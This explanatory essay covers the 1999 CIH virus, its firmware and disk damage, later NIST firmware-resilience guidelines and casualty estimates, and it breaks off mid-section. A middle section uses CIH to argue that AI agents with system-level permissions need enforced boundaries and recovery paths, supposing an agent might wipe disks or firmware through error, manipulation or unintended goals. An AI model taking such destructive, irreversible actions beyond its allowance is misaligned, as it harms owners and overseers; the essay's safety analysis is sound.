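# The CIH virus as a precedent for irreversible actions by AI agents with system-level permissions

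## What was CIH, and why compare it with an AI agent?

CIH, which the press called the Chernobyl virus, was a computer virus that infected programs on Windows 95 and 98. Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote it in 1998, and on 26 April 1999 it struck hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. CIH wiped disks, as many earlier viruses had, but it also attacked firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips that starts the device and runs its hardware. A PC with ruined firmware does not start. In *Memories of the Chernobyl virus*, the antivirus veteran Cluley (2011) recalled CIH as the first virus he and his colleagues had met whose damage needed a hardware fix.

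People now let AI models run commands on computers, sometimes with authority over disks, firmware and device settings. CIH is relevant because it is a well-documented example of software using that kind of access to do harm that software could not undo. How good a precedent it is depends on the details, beginning with how a PC starts.

### From the power button to the desktop

A PC starts in stages, and each stage loads the next.

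1. **Firmware.** When the power comes on, the computer's working memory is empty. The processor fetches its first instructions from a chip on the motherboard, the main circuit board. The firmware in that chip is the BIOS (its modern successor is UEFI). The part that runs first is the boot block, a small piece without which the machine cannot start. The rest of the BIOS then tests the memory and finds the keyboard, screen and disks.
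2. **Disk.** The BIOS looks for a disk it can start from and loads a short program from the very beginning of it. The same region holds the table that shows how the disk is divided up.
3. **Operating system.** That short program brings in the core of Windows or another operating system, which loads everything else, ending with the desktop.

A repair program is software, so it needs every stage beneath it to work. If a word processor breaks, the owner can reinstall it from the desktop. If Windows itself breaks, the owner can start the machine from a CD or floppy disk and repair the hard disk from there, because the BIOS still works. If the boot block is gone, startup fails before the processor can look for another disk. Ducklin (2018), in *20 years ago today! What we can learn from the CIH virus*, an article for the security company Sophos, put the failure at about a nanosecond after each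 restart.

An "unbootable" machine, meaning one that can't start, may therefore have a problem with its disk, which software can fix, or with its firmware, which often requires someone to open the case.

By 1998 PC makers had largely replaced BIOS chips that were fixed at the factory with flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and which software can rewrite. Owners could now install a BIOS update without touching the chip. A virus could also rewrite the BIOS on the many PCs that had no effective write protection (a hardware or software lock that stops a chip or disk from being changed). PCs did not yet use signed updates, which a device installs only after checking the maker's cryptographic signature.

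### A student's virus

Chen studied computer engineering at the Tatung Institute of Technology in Taipei. The virus contained the text "CIH v1.2 TTIT", and antivirus researchers named it CIH before anyone knew what the letters meant. According to Cluley, they were the initials of Chen and his college. Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* reports that Chen later claimed he wrote the virus to challenge antivirus companies, which he felt overstated what their products could detect.

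The link with Chernobyl is probably a coincidence. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky dates the first version to 26 April 1998, so the virus went off on the anniversary of its own creation, which was also the anniversary of the 1986 reactor disaster. In the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan College Says Ex-Student Wrote Virus* (1999), the dean of student affairs says the college gave Chen a demerit in April 1998, when the virus began to damage a data system that several colleges shared. If both dates are right, the virus was spreading within four days. The college did not expel him, because he had warned fellow students not to spread it.

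Antivirus companies first saw CIH in Taiwan in June 1998. Kaspersky traces its escape to a post on a local internet forum, possibly made by mistake, and within a week it had been seen in Austria, Australia, Israel and Britain. By August, the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (1998) had confirmed reports of four variants in circulation, all with the firmware attack. One was set to go off on 26 April, two on 26 June, and one on the 26th of every month. Most of the infections reported to the magazine were of the April variant, so most victims would not see the damage until the following April.

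The payload of a virus is the part that does something other than spread. CIH's payload overwrote the beginning of each hard disk in the computer, so the machine could no longer start from the disk or find the files on it. It also wrote garbage into the BIOS chip if the hardware allowed it, which left the machine unable to start until someone repaired or replaced the chip or the motherboard.

On every other day of the year, CIH only copied itself, but it spread quickly. Opening a clean program on an infected machine was enough to infect the program, and its file stayed the same size, so nothing looked different. Virus Bulletin warned that over an office network, the virus could reach any program file that the infected PC's user had permission to change, whatever operating system the server ran. Microsoft's shared folders gave full access by default, and far too many people never changed that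 setting. CIH needed no special authority to spread, only the user's own permissions.

### How it travelled

CIH first spread through pirated software, but much of its later spread came through reputable suppliers, so even careful users were at risk.

On 20 July 1998, Wireplay, a British online gaming service, began sending out an infected update of its software, and it continued for more than 27 hours. Four days later, someone found infected drivers (the programs through which Windows operates a device) for a Yamaha CD recorder on Yamaha's own download server. Some later accounts call this a firmware upgrade, but Virus Bulletin, writing within weeks, describes drivers. Only one file was infected, and it sat in an installation package within a compressed archive, where a virus scanner could easily miss it. In September 1998, a British and a Hungarian magazine both gave away cover CDs with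 some twenty infected programs on them.

Virus Bulletin also spoke to a software company that insisted on anonymity. In the last phase of testing a new product, the program's built-in self-check detected a change in its main file. The company traced the infection to one programmer's PC, which had needed a new motherboard after a colleague switched it on during the programmer's holiday, on 26 June. So CIH had already damaged firmware ten months before its main strike, and the company caught the virus only because its product happened to check itself.

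The Register's *Big Blue catches cold with PC virus* (1999) reported IBM's admission that it too had exposed some of its computers to CIH, through human error during the manufacture of Aptiva home PCs in the United States. According to IBM's *Aptiva* (1999), a service document for dealers, the factory built the suspect machines between 5 and 17 March 1999, so they reached customers only weeks before the trigger date. IBM offered dealers $20 in labour for each machine they cleaned.

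Owners got a separate notice, IBM's *Aptiva* guidance on the virus. Their computers came with an antivirus program installed, in the newest version available when IBM designed the model. One sign of infection was a message from this program saying that one of its own files had been altered. Owners could download a fix or reinstall everything from the recovery CD, which erased all their files. IBM told anyone still unsure by the night of 25 April to unplug the computer until the 27th. The notice mentioned the hard disk but not the BIOS.

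The editorial in Virus Bulletin had already complained the summer before that people kept asking which websites to avoid, when the question to ask about any new software was "Where have you been before today". A buyer of a new IBM computer had no practical way to answer that question.

### What became of Chen

Taiwanese investigators identified Chen, then 24 and doing his military service, within days of the April 1999 strike. He admitted writing the virus but was freed because, as The Irish Times' *Taiwan virus suspect freed* reports, investigators found it difficult to charge him without a local plaintiff. The law required a victim's complaint, and CIH had left most computer users in Taiwan unaffected while doing heavy damage in South Korea, Turkey and China. A police section chief told the Taipei Times (2000) that no company, official or individual had filed a complaint.

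That changed after the virus activated again on 26 April 2000 and wrecked the hard disk of a Taiwanese high school student, who complained. Police detained Chen that September. The Register's *Chernobyl virus author faces 3-years in chokey* (2000) predicted a trial, with up to three years in prison if the court found him guilty. The trial seems never to have happened. Ducklin reports that, as far as he knows, no court ever tried or convicted Chen, and Cluley could find nothing beyond a reprimand. Chen had meanwhile found work at a software company because of his notoriety.

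Taiwan then added a chapter on computer crime to its Criminal Code. The Ministry of Justice records that Chapter 36, Articles 358 to 363, became official on 25 June 2003. *Chapter on Computer Crime Added to Penal Code*, by the lawyer Ting, says that a person who produces a virus that causes loss to somebody else faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$200,000, or both. The prosecutor 葉, who attended the drafting, explains in *我國刑法電腦犯罪修正條文之立法比較及實務問題研究* that making a malicious program, under Article 362, can be prosecuted without a victim's complaint, which would have mattered in 1999. Most offences in the chapter still need a complaint, including breaking into a private computer and deleting its data.

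Article 362, though, covers only programs made specifically to commit the chapter's offences, and only when they cause actual harm. 葉 reviewed six or seven years of Taiwanese computer crime and found very few cases that would qualify, the Chernobyl virus among them. The article does not cover a program built for legitimate work that then destroys a disk, which is the kind of program at issue with AI agents.

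### AI agents and the argument from CIH

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, like running commands or changing settings. A person gives it a goal, such as finding out why a server is slow. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program runs it on the computer and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose the next command. This loop continues until the model judges the task finished or someone stops it.

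What those commands can change depends on the account they run under and has little to do with the model's intelligence. Under an ordinary user's account, an agent can alter or delete that user's files. System-level permission is the authority to change the operating system, disks, firmware or device configuration, as an administrator can. An agent with this permission can erase and repartition a disk, switch off security software, change a router's settings, or start the manufacturer's firmware update program.

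One current example is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced in 2025, which monitors customers' applications and servers in Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, which means keeping large computer services running.) It investigates the causes of faults and can restart a service or add capacity to it. The customer decides which resources it may change and whether a person must approve each change first. It acts through the cloud's management controls, well above the firmware of the physical machines. An agent started from an administrator's command line on a PC is much closer to the hardware, because it can run whatever the administrator can run.

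The argument from CIH to agents of this kind has three steps:

1. Software with low-level write access can do damage that software cannot repair.
2. Some AI agents have such access.
3. Therefore those agents need strict permission boundaries and a recovery path.

A permission boundary is a limit on an agent's actions that is enforced outside the model, regardless of what the model decides. An account without write access to the firmware is a permission boundary, but a prompt instruction to leave the firmware alone is not, because it works only if the model complies. A recovery path is the stored copy, authority and working equipment needed to restore an earlier state. All three are necessary, since even a perfect BIOS backup is little help to an owner whose only computer will not start.

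The first step relies on the idea of an irreversible action, one after which whoever took it cannot restore the earlier state with the means available to them. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on who is trying to reverse it and at what cost. In 1999, a PC owner with only software usually could not restore an overwritten BIOS. A technician with a chip programmer and a good copy of the BIOS could restore it if the chip sat in a socket. On many boards the chip was soldered down, which Ducklin considers to have made that repair practically impossible at the time, and the owner had to buy a new motherboard. If the manufacturer had supplied one free, that would have been compensation, which makes up for an action, such as with a refund or a replacement part, but does not restore the earlier state.

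CIH is most relevant to step one, but it proves that step only for the PCs of 1998. Step two is about how people set up their agents, and a virus from the 1990s is not evidence of that. Step three requires a reason to expect that an agent with this access would ever use it destructively, which the first two steps don't provide. Chen programmed CIH to do damage on a set date. With an agent, the damage would have to come from a mistake, an attacker who misleads it, or a goal its makers never intended. The argument also assumes that boundaries and recovery paths would work and would cost less than the damage they prevent.

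## Why could an ordinary program overwrite the BIOS in 1998, and what stops it now?

CIH could ruin a BIOS because two protections were missing. Windows 95 and 98 let ordinary programs access hardware directly, and the flash chip on many PCs accepted whatever a program wrote to it. Either protection would have saved the firmware, and the one in the operating system would also have saved the hard disk.

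### Windows 95 and 98 left the core exposed

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, disks and other devices. On a system that properly separates programs from the kernel, an ordinary program can't access the hardware directly. It has to send a request to the kernel, which can reject it. This works only if the program can't change the kernel, so the system has to block the program's access to the kernel's memory.

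In Windows 3.x, any program could overwrite the memory of any other program, or memory reserved for Windows itself, according to ITPro Today's *Windows NT Architecture, Part 1*. Windows 95 improved on this by giving each program its own memory, but ordinary programs could still change parts of the system's memory. Changing that memory by mistake usually caused a crash, but a hostile program could use the same weakness to run with the kernel's privileges.

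Windows 95 and 98 also didn't reserve any powers for an administrator account, so in practice any program a user opened had close to system-level permission.

Microsoft had a commercial reason for this design. In a comparison with Windows NT, its system for more demanding business use, Microsoft explained that Windows 95 users needed "the highest level of compatibility" with the applications and device drivers they already owned. Many older programs were written to control the hardware directly, and strict separation would have broken them.

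### Why CIH failed on Windows NT

Windows NT kept applications out of the kernel's and device drivers' memory. According to Microsoft's documentation for version 4.0, *Reliability and Robustness*, an application could not read or write outside its own memory and could reach the kernel only through a defined set of requests.

This stopped CIH completely. Virus Bulletin reported that the virus could not stay active in memory under NT, so it could not infect other files or set off its payload. Indiana University's *What is the CIH virus, and how do I remove it?* adds that Windows 2000 and XP, which Microsoft built on NT, were also safe. The virus could run only on Windows 95, 98 and Me.

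A Windows 98 PC could still infect programs stored on an NT server over the office network, and the server could then pass the virus to other Windows 98 users without being damaged itself.

This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because NT and Windows 98 ran on the same kinds of PC, often with the same unprotected BIOS chips, and the virus was identical. The operating system made the difference, although Microsoft had not designed NT with CIH in mind.

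Chen wrote his virus for Windows 95, though, so its failure on NT doesn't show that NT would have stopped every program. NT also let administrators install device drivers that ran inside the kernel. The comparison supports only the claim that a program relying on a lack of separation failed on a system that enforced separation.

Separation is also a matter of degree. In NT 4.0, Microsoft moved the graphics system into the kernel to make it faster. *Reliability and Robustness* acknowledges that a graphics fault could then bring down the whole operating system. Microsoft didn't bring the NT design to home users until Windows XP in 2001.

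### How the write-protect jumper disappeared

Some motherboards had a jumper that could lock the BIOS chip. A jumper is a small connector that a person moves by hand to open or close a circuit. With the jumper in the protected position, no software could rewrite the chip, so CIH could not overwrite the firmware even on Windows 98.

In July 1998, Virus Bulletin reported on these jumpers. A month later, in "Flashpoint", the magazine warned that it might have caused "undue optimism". Its staff had looked more closely at current motherboards and now believed that most could not be protected. McAfee's *W32.CIH.Spacefiller* (1998) reported that August that some computers had a jumper or switch, while some newer ones had no working protection.

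The newer boards were more vulnerable because flash chips had improved. Older chips needed a separate voltage for writing, which a board designer could route through a jumper. Disconnecting that supply made writing impossible. By 1998, many chips could write at 5 volts or less, and Virus Bulletin reported some that needed only 2.7. These chips could draw the power for writing from their ordinary supply, and many had that connection built in, which left the designer nowhere to put a jumper.

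Manufacturers also wanted fewer jumpers and more soldered parts because both made boards cheaper. Nobody seems to have set out to remove a security feature, but the lock had depended on an inconvenient property of the old chips, and newer chips didn't have that property.

On boards that had a write-protect jumper, the maker often left writing enabled at the factory so that owners could install updates without opening the case. Virus Bulletin suggested that owners test the protection by switching it on, trying to install the maker's own BIOS update, and comparing the chip's contents before and after. If the contents had not changed, the protection worked.

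The security company Sophos ran viruses on test PCs, so it could have lost many motherboards to CIH. Ducklin recalls that its staff modified the vulnerable machines by hand, adding a front-panel switch that blocked all writing to the BIOS. They worried about broken PCs, but also about a PC that seemed fine and carried a subtle firmware change, which would survive even a complete reinstallation of everything on the disk. A hardware lock was therefore practical on at least some PCs of the time, for people willing to rewire them.

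### No signature, and a secret that wasn't secret

With no lock, the last safeguard against a bad write would have been to check the data being written, but PCs in 1998 didn't do this. BIOS updates carried no signature, and the machine had no means of checking one, so the chip accepted CIH's garbage data just as it accepted the manufacturer's updates.

The chips had a safeguard against accidental writes. A program could release it, but most programmers had no reason to learn how. Ducklin calls this "security through obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only while outsiders don't know how something works. The safeguard was a reasonable defence against a stray error, but it offered very little against someone who had read the chip makers' own documentation, which explained how to release it.

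CIH still failed to damage the BIOS on most machines. Sophos estimated at the time that about 75% of computers in the UK were immune to that part of the payload, because the virus's method didn't work with every chipset (the chips that connect the processor to the rest of the board). Most PCs escaped because hardware designs varied and many were incompatible with CIH, rather than because they had write protection. That variety became important later, when the industry began to standardise its firmware.

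In its description of CIH, last updated on 19 August 1998, McAfee said its own tests had not yet produced either the disk damage or the BIOS damage from the virus's payload.

### Why makers could not simply lock the chip

Locking the whole flash chip would have interfered with Plug and Play, then a recent addition to PCs, which recognises new devices and sets them up automatically. To save work at each start, the BIOS kept a record of the installed devices and their settings. Designers stored this record in the same chip as the BIOS because it had to survive without power and change whenever the owner added or removed a device. A lock would have blocked those changes, so Virus Bulletin told readers that even if their board had one, using it "may not be a good idea".

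Owners would also have lost easy updates. Most of the PC makers whose websites Virus Bulletin checked told customers to install the latest BIOS before upgrading to Windows 98. The magazine suspected that easy updates had encouraged companies to ship unfinished firmware and fix it later. The usual defence was that larger, more complex systems inevitably contain more errors, which worried the magazine because people were coming to depend on these machines. Still, if nobody can update a BIOS, any faults found in it later can't be fixed.

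"Flashpoint" proposed a compromise. The chip would have a small area that was always writable, for the Plug and Play record, and a larger area for the BIOS that became writable only after a person took some deliberate physical action. But as far as the magazine could tell, BIOS writers put the record wherever it suited them, so a chip designer could not easily separate the two areas.

Some motherboards already made the damage repairable by keeping a very small recovery program in memory that no software could rewrite. If the main BIOS was ruined, the owner moved a jumper or switch, and this program started the machine with only the bare minimum of hardware working. The owner could then install a BIOS as in a normal upgrade.

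This gave the owner a machine that could run a repair, which most CIH victims lacked. The owner still needed a good copy of the BIOS, and probably another computer to get it with. Virus Bulletin called CIH victims with such a board "fortunate".

### Signed updates and a lock that closes by itself

In April 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-147; Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011), which sets out how PCs in general should protect their BIOS from unauthorised changes. NIST writes security guidelines for federal agencies, and companies often adopt them too.

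Cooper and colleagues name CIH as the only publicly known malware aimed at the BIOS that had infected a significant number of computers by the time NIST acted, thirteen years later. They were more concerned about UEFI, which the industry was then adopting in place of the old BIOS. Because UEFI follows a common specification, a single piece of malware might work on many more machines. Andrew Regenscheid, one of Cooper's co-authors, says in Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* that NIST saw a chance "to influence the next generation".

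The guidelines centre on signed updates. The manufacturer uses a secret key to produce a signature for each update. The PC holds a related public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before replacing its firmware, the PC uses this key to check that the signature matches the file. If anyone has altered the file since the manufacturer signed it, the check fails and the PC refuses the update.

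An attacker might instead offer a genuine old update that has a known flaw. Cooper and colleagues recommend that the PC block unauthorised returns to such versions, for example by comparing version numbers. An organisation can require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's, so that its PCs install only updates it has approved.

A signature check doesn't protect the BIOS if a program can bypass the update process and write directly to the chip. The guidelines require a lock on the BIOS that takes effect during startup, before the PC runs any software that an attacker could have changed. They recommend that hardware enforce the lock, which does not have to cover the configuration data that the BIOS uses. Virus Bulletin called for a similar arrangement in 1998 that would protect the BIOS code while leaving its settings writable.

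Cooper and colleagues also require the designer to make sure that no component can change the BIOS outside the approved process. This rule covers more than the main processor, because disk controllers and small processors elsewhere on the board may also be able to write to memory.

The 2011 guidelines allow one exception, an optional local update by someone physically present at the machine. The PC may also require an administrator's password or a physical lock, such as a motherboard jumper. The exception is meant for installing the first BIOS, or for repairing one too damaged to run the signature check. This reverses the jumper's role in 1998, when the chip could be overwritten unless someone had set the jumper to prevent it.

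Digital signatures were already well known in 1998, and Murugiah Souppaya, another of the writers, told Route Fifty that most of the recommendations "are not advanced techniques". Manufacturers had lacked a reason to spend money on them.

### Were CIH's weaknesses really gone by 2011?

Cooper and colleagues state that CIH relied on several vulnerabilities "that are not present in modern machines", but they don't list them. They are surely right about the virus itself, because Microsoft had replaced Windows 95 and 98 with systems descended from NT long before 2011.

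It is less convincing as a claim about each gap separately. The same passage describes how security researchers in 2009 put their own code into BIOSes that still accepted unsigned updates, so at least one of the protections missing in 1998 was still missing on some PCs eleven years later. Other researchers that year bypassed the signature check on a newer system's updates by exploiting a programming error in its firmware.

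The guidelines don't stop someone from tampering with a PC before delivery, replacing the chip, or installing a bad BIOS in person. They cover firmware stored with the main BIOS, but not the separate firmware in graphics cards, network cards and hard drives. Cooper and colleagues aimed the guidelines at business computers first and expected consumer models to follow. They warned that suitable products might not be available immediately.

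### From keeping attackers out to getting the machine back

In May 2018, NIST published Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), which starts from the possibility that protection will sometimes fail. The public draft, released a year earlier, describes the danger as an attack that leaves a system inoperable, "perhaps permanently" (Regenscheid, 2017).

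The draft rests on three principles. Protection prevents unauthorised changes, largely by the methods of the 2011 guidelines. Detection means the machine can identify corruption in its firmware or important settings, and recovery means it can restore them. The draft also covers much more than the BIOS, because a computer may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, including some in power supplies and fans.

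The central requirement for recovery is that a successful attack on the firmware must not, by itself, make the firmware unrecoverable. Most PCs that lost their BIOS to CIH would not have met this requirement, because they had no independent copy of the BIOS and nothing that could run to restore one.

Suppose that a PC meets the draft's guidelines in full, and that the power fails during a BIOS update. The update and the repair would go roughly as follows:

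1. **Checking the update.** The owner starts the manufacturer's update program in Windows. It saves the new firmware to a temporary area and restarts the PC. A protected part of the existing firmware checks the signature. If the file is damaged or forged, the PC rejects it and carries on with the old version.
2. **Writing it.** The file is genuine, so the PC begins to install it. Some designs write the new version to a spare area of flash and switch over only when it has passed the check. A power cut then does no harm, because the old version is still there. This PC overwrites its only working copy, and the power fails halfway through.
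3. **Detecting the damage.** When the power returns, a small protected program runs first. The interrupted update has not touched it. It checks the main firmware, finds that the contents don't match what the manufacturer signed, and does not run them.
4. **Restoring a copy.** The protected program finds a recovery copy, which the PC has kept safe separately from the firmware in daily use. It checks the signature on this copy too, and then installs it. A device without enough storage for a spare copy can download one over a network, with the same check.
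5. **Restoring the settings.** The interrupted update may have left settings that the restored version can't use. The PC goes back to the last settings known to work, or to the factory defaults, and starts normally.

The owner has lost some time but can try the update again. On most PCs in 1998, a power cut at the same moment could have left the boot block incomplete, and the process would have ended at step 3 with nothing to run.

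Recovery doesn't have to be automatic. A company with thousands of damaged machines will probably want them to repair themselves, while another may prefer each PC to stop and wait for an administrator. Regenscheid's draft gives two good reasons for caution. Overwriting the damaged firmware can destroy evidence of how the attack happened. The recovery copy may also contain the flaw that let the attacker in, so the machine can be attacked and repaired repeatedly.

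A more basic limit is that a signature identifies the source of an update but doesn't prove that it works, so a faulty version signed by the manufacturer passes the check. Someone may then have to authorise a return to an older version, which the PC would normally refuse for security reasons.

The draft also distinguishes an update's authenticity, which the manufacturer vouches for, from permission to install it, which the owner gives. Software running with the owner's authority, such as an AI agent, may be able to give that permission for them.

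### What has changed by 2026

Both sets of guidelines still seem to be current. NIST's page listed the 2018 edition of SP 800-193 in February 2026, and NIST announced no revision of either document in its *News & Updates* from 27 July to 4 November 2026.

Samsung's *NIST requirements* adopts the three levels of firmware security in NIST SP 800-193. A "Protected" machine keeps unauthorised changes out but may have no way to repair itself. A "Recoverable" machine can detect damage and undo it. A "Resilient" machine keeps unauthorised changes out and can also repair itself. The distinction is useful to buyers because a PC with signed updates may not have a recovery copy of its firmware.

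Recovery is also available in EDK II, the open-source UEFI code base from which many companies build their firmware. *Signed Recovery*, part of the EDK II documentation, describes a way to restore corrupted firmware from a signed copy so that an attack can't permanently disable the machine.

Data centres have an even stronger reason to automate the process, since sending someone to each server is slow and expensive. *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, an Electronic Design article by the Infineon engineer Nilesh Badodekar, describes a server that checks its firmware in stages. A hardware component checks the first piece before the server runs it, and that piece then checks the next. If a check fails, the server stops, replaces the bad firmware with a protected "golden" copy and restarts. It also records what it loaded, so an administrator can compare the record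 with the expected values.

Infineon sells memory chips for this purpose, so the article is partly an advertisement. Like Samsung's documentation, it is good evidence that companies design products around SP 800-193. It doesn't show what share of computers now in use could restore their own firmware.

### Devices that still fall short

Small components are often the weakest. Regenscheid's draft acknowledges that full protection may be impractical for some components and that a platform may not be able to provide all three capabilities for every one. If a computer needs a component to start, damage to that component may stop the whole machine. Some components can rely on a more capable one to check and restore their firmware, but only if the designer has provided for it.

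Open designs for such a helper are incomplete. *Firmware Resiliency*, part of OpenPRoT's specification for an open-source component that would guard a computer's firmware, adopts the principles of SP 800-193. However, its sections on the component's own resilience and on the devices connected to it contain only "TBD".

Outside PCs and servers, many devices never receive an update. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), the announcement of the final guidelines, notes that almost all electronic devices contain some firmware and that owners may rarely or never update it. Some of this firmware is permanent, so a program can't overwrite it. Firmware is worse off if software can change it and it has no signature check and no spare copy. In 2018, twenty years after CIH had shown the problem with PCs, Ducklin was still warning makers of internet-connected devices not to rely on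 hidden passwords and other supposed secrets.

Guidance for these devices is still changing. In June 2026, NIST published a draft of *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), which covers the security requirements that US agencies should set for connected products. On 31 August, NIST began revising the catalogue of requirements that accompanies an earlier version of the guidelines. Cost remains an obstacle, as it was for motherboard makers in 1998. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026) suggest in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that pilot projects and suitable purchasing requirements could reduce the economic barriers to secure hardware.

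Signed updates will also need work. On 27 October 2026, NIST published its report on the transition to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A device can accept updates signed with a new method only if it has a program that can check the new signatures. Some devices keep their checking program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This protects it very well from something like CIH, but Regenscheid's draft points out that the manufacturer can't correct the code either.

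## How much damage did CIH do, and how much could be undone?

CIH struck several hundred thousand PCs on Monday 26 April 1999, when few PCs had any of these protections. Most victims probably lost the data at the beginning of a hard disk but kept their firmware, and software could fully repair many of those disks. The permanent losses were mainly files with no other copy.

### Who counted, and what they counted

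Nobody kept an official worldwide count. Antivirus researcher Eugene Kaspersky wrote in Virus Bulletin (1999) that he would "approximate" the result as half a million incidents, but in the same sentence he described them as half a million computers "destroyed in one day". He reported that newspapers didn't appear and that about half the banks in a former Soviet country could not process transactions, but he didn't explain how he reached his total.

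The Washington Post put the number of computers hit at more than 600,000, according to Linux Today's *Chernobyl virus wipes out Windows computers worldwide*. In September 2000, the Taipei Times reported more than half a million on the day the virus struck and over 700,000 in all. The national figures came mostly from officials and local newspapers, and CBS News repeated several of them the week of the attack.

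| Where | PCs | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 500,000 | Eugene Kaspersky in Virus Bulletin, his own approximation |
| World | more than 600,000 | The Washington Post, quoted by Linux Today |
| Turkey | about 300,000 | Press reports |
| South Korea | about 240,000 | Reports covering some 1,000 companies, 300 universities and 200 public bodies |
| China | more than 100,000, with 5% seriously damaged | State media |
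| Persian Gulf states | up to 70,000 | Press reports |
| India | at least 10,000 | The Indian Express, quoted by CBS News, from owners who reported trouble |
| United States | at least 2,328 | CERT, the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, from confirmed cases |

The national figures add up to more than 720,000 PCs, which is higher than either world total in the table. Either some of the national figures are too high or both world totals are too low.

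The word "affected" is probably the problem. In China, about 95,000 of the 100,000 affected PCs escaped serious damage, so the count must have included many on which the virus did little or nothing. If the Turkish count worked the same way, far fewer than 300,000 machines were wrecked there. CBS News cites two very different reports from local newspapers in the United Arab Emirates, one of hundreds of computers and the other of up to 10% of all computer users.

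CERT's figure is the most reliable in the table, but it is a minimum, because nobody had to report a virus. Another estimate at the time was that fewer than 10,000 of about 50 million American computers were affected. Kaspersky suggested that the US and western Europe suffered relatively little damage because Melissa, a virus that had spread by email a month earlier, had frightened people into updating their antivirus software.

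CIH damaged an infected PC only if the PC was switched on and running an infected program on the trigger date. Kaspersky noted that people with infected PCs at home lost their data only after they got back from the office. In 1998, a Taiwanese semiconductor manufacturer found CIH on 400 of its 1,000 computers and cleaned most of them in time.

Reports of infections were a poor guide to damage. In Virus Bulletin's table for April 1999, CIH accounted for 347 of 5,053 reported incidents, or 6.9%. It ranked seventh, behind five viruses that infected documents and one that infected programs.

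The next strike was much smaller. Kaspersky's *Summary for April 26* (2000) gives interim figures of about 2,000 complaints to the South Korean information ministry, some 400 damaged or infected PCs in Russia, and 200 each in Hungary and South Africa. The Russian figure came from 65 complaints, an average of about six PCs per complaint.

### The figure of 60 million

Many more people have probably read that CIH reached some 60 million machines, a much larger number. Tom's Hardware repeated that belief on the 2026 anniversary and put the commercial cost at about $40 million. The article doesn't attribute either figure to anyone, and the 60 million figure seems to have no traceable source.

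The claim that CIH infected 60 million computers and caused $40 million in damage is also very hard to believe. The highest estimate from 1999 and 2000 is a little over 700,000 computers. Sixty million is more than eighty times that, and more than all the computers then in the United States. Infections could outnumber damaged machines, as they did at the Taiwanese manufacturer, but if half a million machines were struck, the virus would have triggered on fewer than one in a hundred infected PCs that day. The two figures are also inconsistent with each other, since $40 million spread over 60 million computers is about 67 cents each.

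### What did it cost?

The best-known cost figure, $250 million for South Korea, was originally reported as a maximum and later as a minimum. In April 1999, CBS News reported an estimate from the Yonhap news agency, which quoted industry officials as saying that the virus might have affected up to 15% of the country's computers and could cost up to $250 million. Seventeen months later, BetaNews' *Chernobyl Virus Author Arrested In Taiwan* (2000) put the damage at over $250 million.

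The reported number of affected Korean PCs also rose gradually, starting at about 240,000. BetaNews, citing government reports, put it at a quarter of a million. *A Turning Point in Korea’s Cybersecurity Industry (1999)* (2025), a bilingual history by the Korean antivirus company AhnLab, gives 300,000 in the Korean text and "over 300,000" in the English.

The original estimates of how many Korean computers CIH hit differ widely, so the estimated $250 million cost implies very different amounts per PC. Korean officials thought about 4% of the country's computers had been hit, while Yonhap put the share at 15%. If 4% meant 240,000 PCs, the country had roughly 6 million, and 15% would be 900,000. The cost per PC would then be about $1,040 using the officials' figure and about $280 using Yonhap's.

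Nobody published a breakdown of the losses into parts, repairs and lost work. The Washington Post's worldwide estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars" covered both wrecked equipment and lost business. The dollar figures are reliable to little more than an order of magnitude. The disruption in Korea was certainly real. AhnLab normally took 200 calls for help a day, but received 2,500 in the first two days.

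### Why a wiped disk was often recoverable

In a letter in the June 1999 issue of Virus Bulletin, a reader asked whether the 300,000 or more computers that stopped working had been fixed, and complained that he had seen no follow-up. The best evidence about the disks comes from Steve Gibson, whose small American company sold the disk-repair program SpinRite and who wrote a free repair program for CIH's victims.

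CIH overwrote the first megabyte of each hard disk. On a disk of 4 gigabytes, that is about one part in 4,000, and the contents of most files lay beyond it. The virus had destroyed the records that Windows needed to find them. Gibson Research Corporation's *CIH Virus FREE Data Recovery!* lists what the beginning of a disk held, in this order:

1. The partition table, which shows how the disk is divided into sections called partitions.
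2. The boot sector, which describes the layout of the first partition.
3. The file allocation table, or FAT. Windows stored files in small blocks called clusters, and a long file could be scattered over many of them. The FAT recorded which cluster came next. Windows kept two copies, one straight after the other.
4. The root directory, the top-level list of files and folders.

A program could reconstruct the partition table and the boot sector from the rest of the disk, but not the file allocation table (FAT). Full recovery therefore depended on whether the second copy of the FAT had survived, which it did only if the first copy was large enough to place the second beyond the area CIH overwrote.

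Newer disks used a version called FAT32, in which each entry took 4 bytes. A 1-gigabyte partition with 4-kilobyte clusters had 262,144 clusters, so each copy of its FAT took up exactly 1 megabyte. The first copy filled the area that CIH wiped, and the second came after that area and was not overwritten. On larger disks, the second copy was usually even further from the wiped area.

The older version, FAT16, had at most about 65,500 entries of 2 bytes each, so one copy of the table took up no more than 128 kilobytes. Both copies and the root directory right after them fit within the first megabyte, so CIH destroyed all three.

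Only the first partition suffered this damage. A program could recover any others by rebuilding the partition table, whichever version they used. Someone who kept Windows on the first partition and documents on the second could lose Windows but recover all the documents.

An older PC was more likely to have a working write-protect jumper for its BIOS, but also more likely to have a FAT16 disk that its owner could not fully recover.

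### Three weeks to a free repair

Gibson's office began getting calls on 27 April. He received the first damaged disk the next evening, and by 6:15 pm on 30 April he had rebuilt it by hand with all its data, according to Gibson Research Corporation's *CIH Virus Recovery Research Diary*. A second disk took him minutes. An expert with physical access to the disk could undo the damage within days of the virus triggering.

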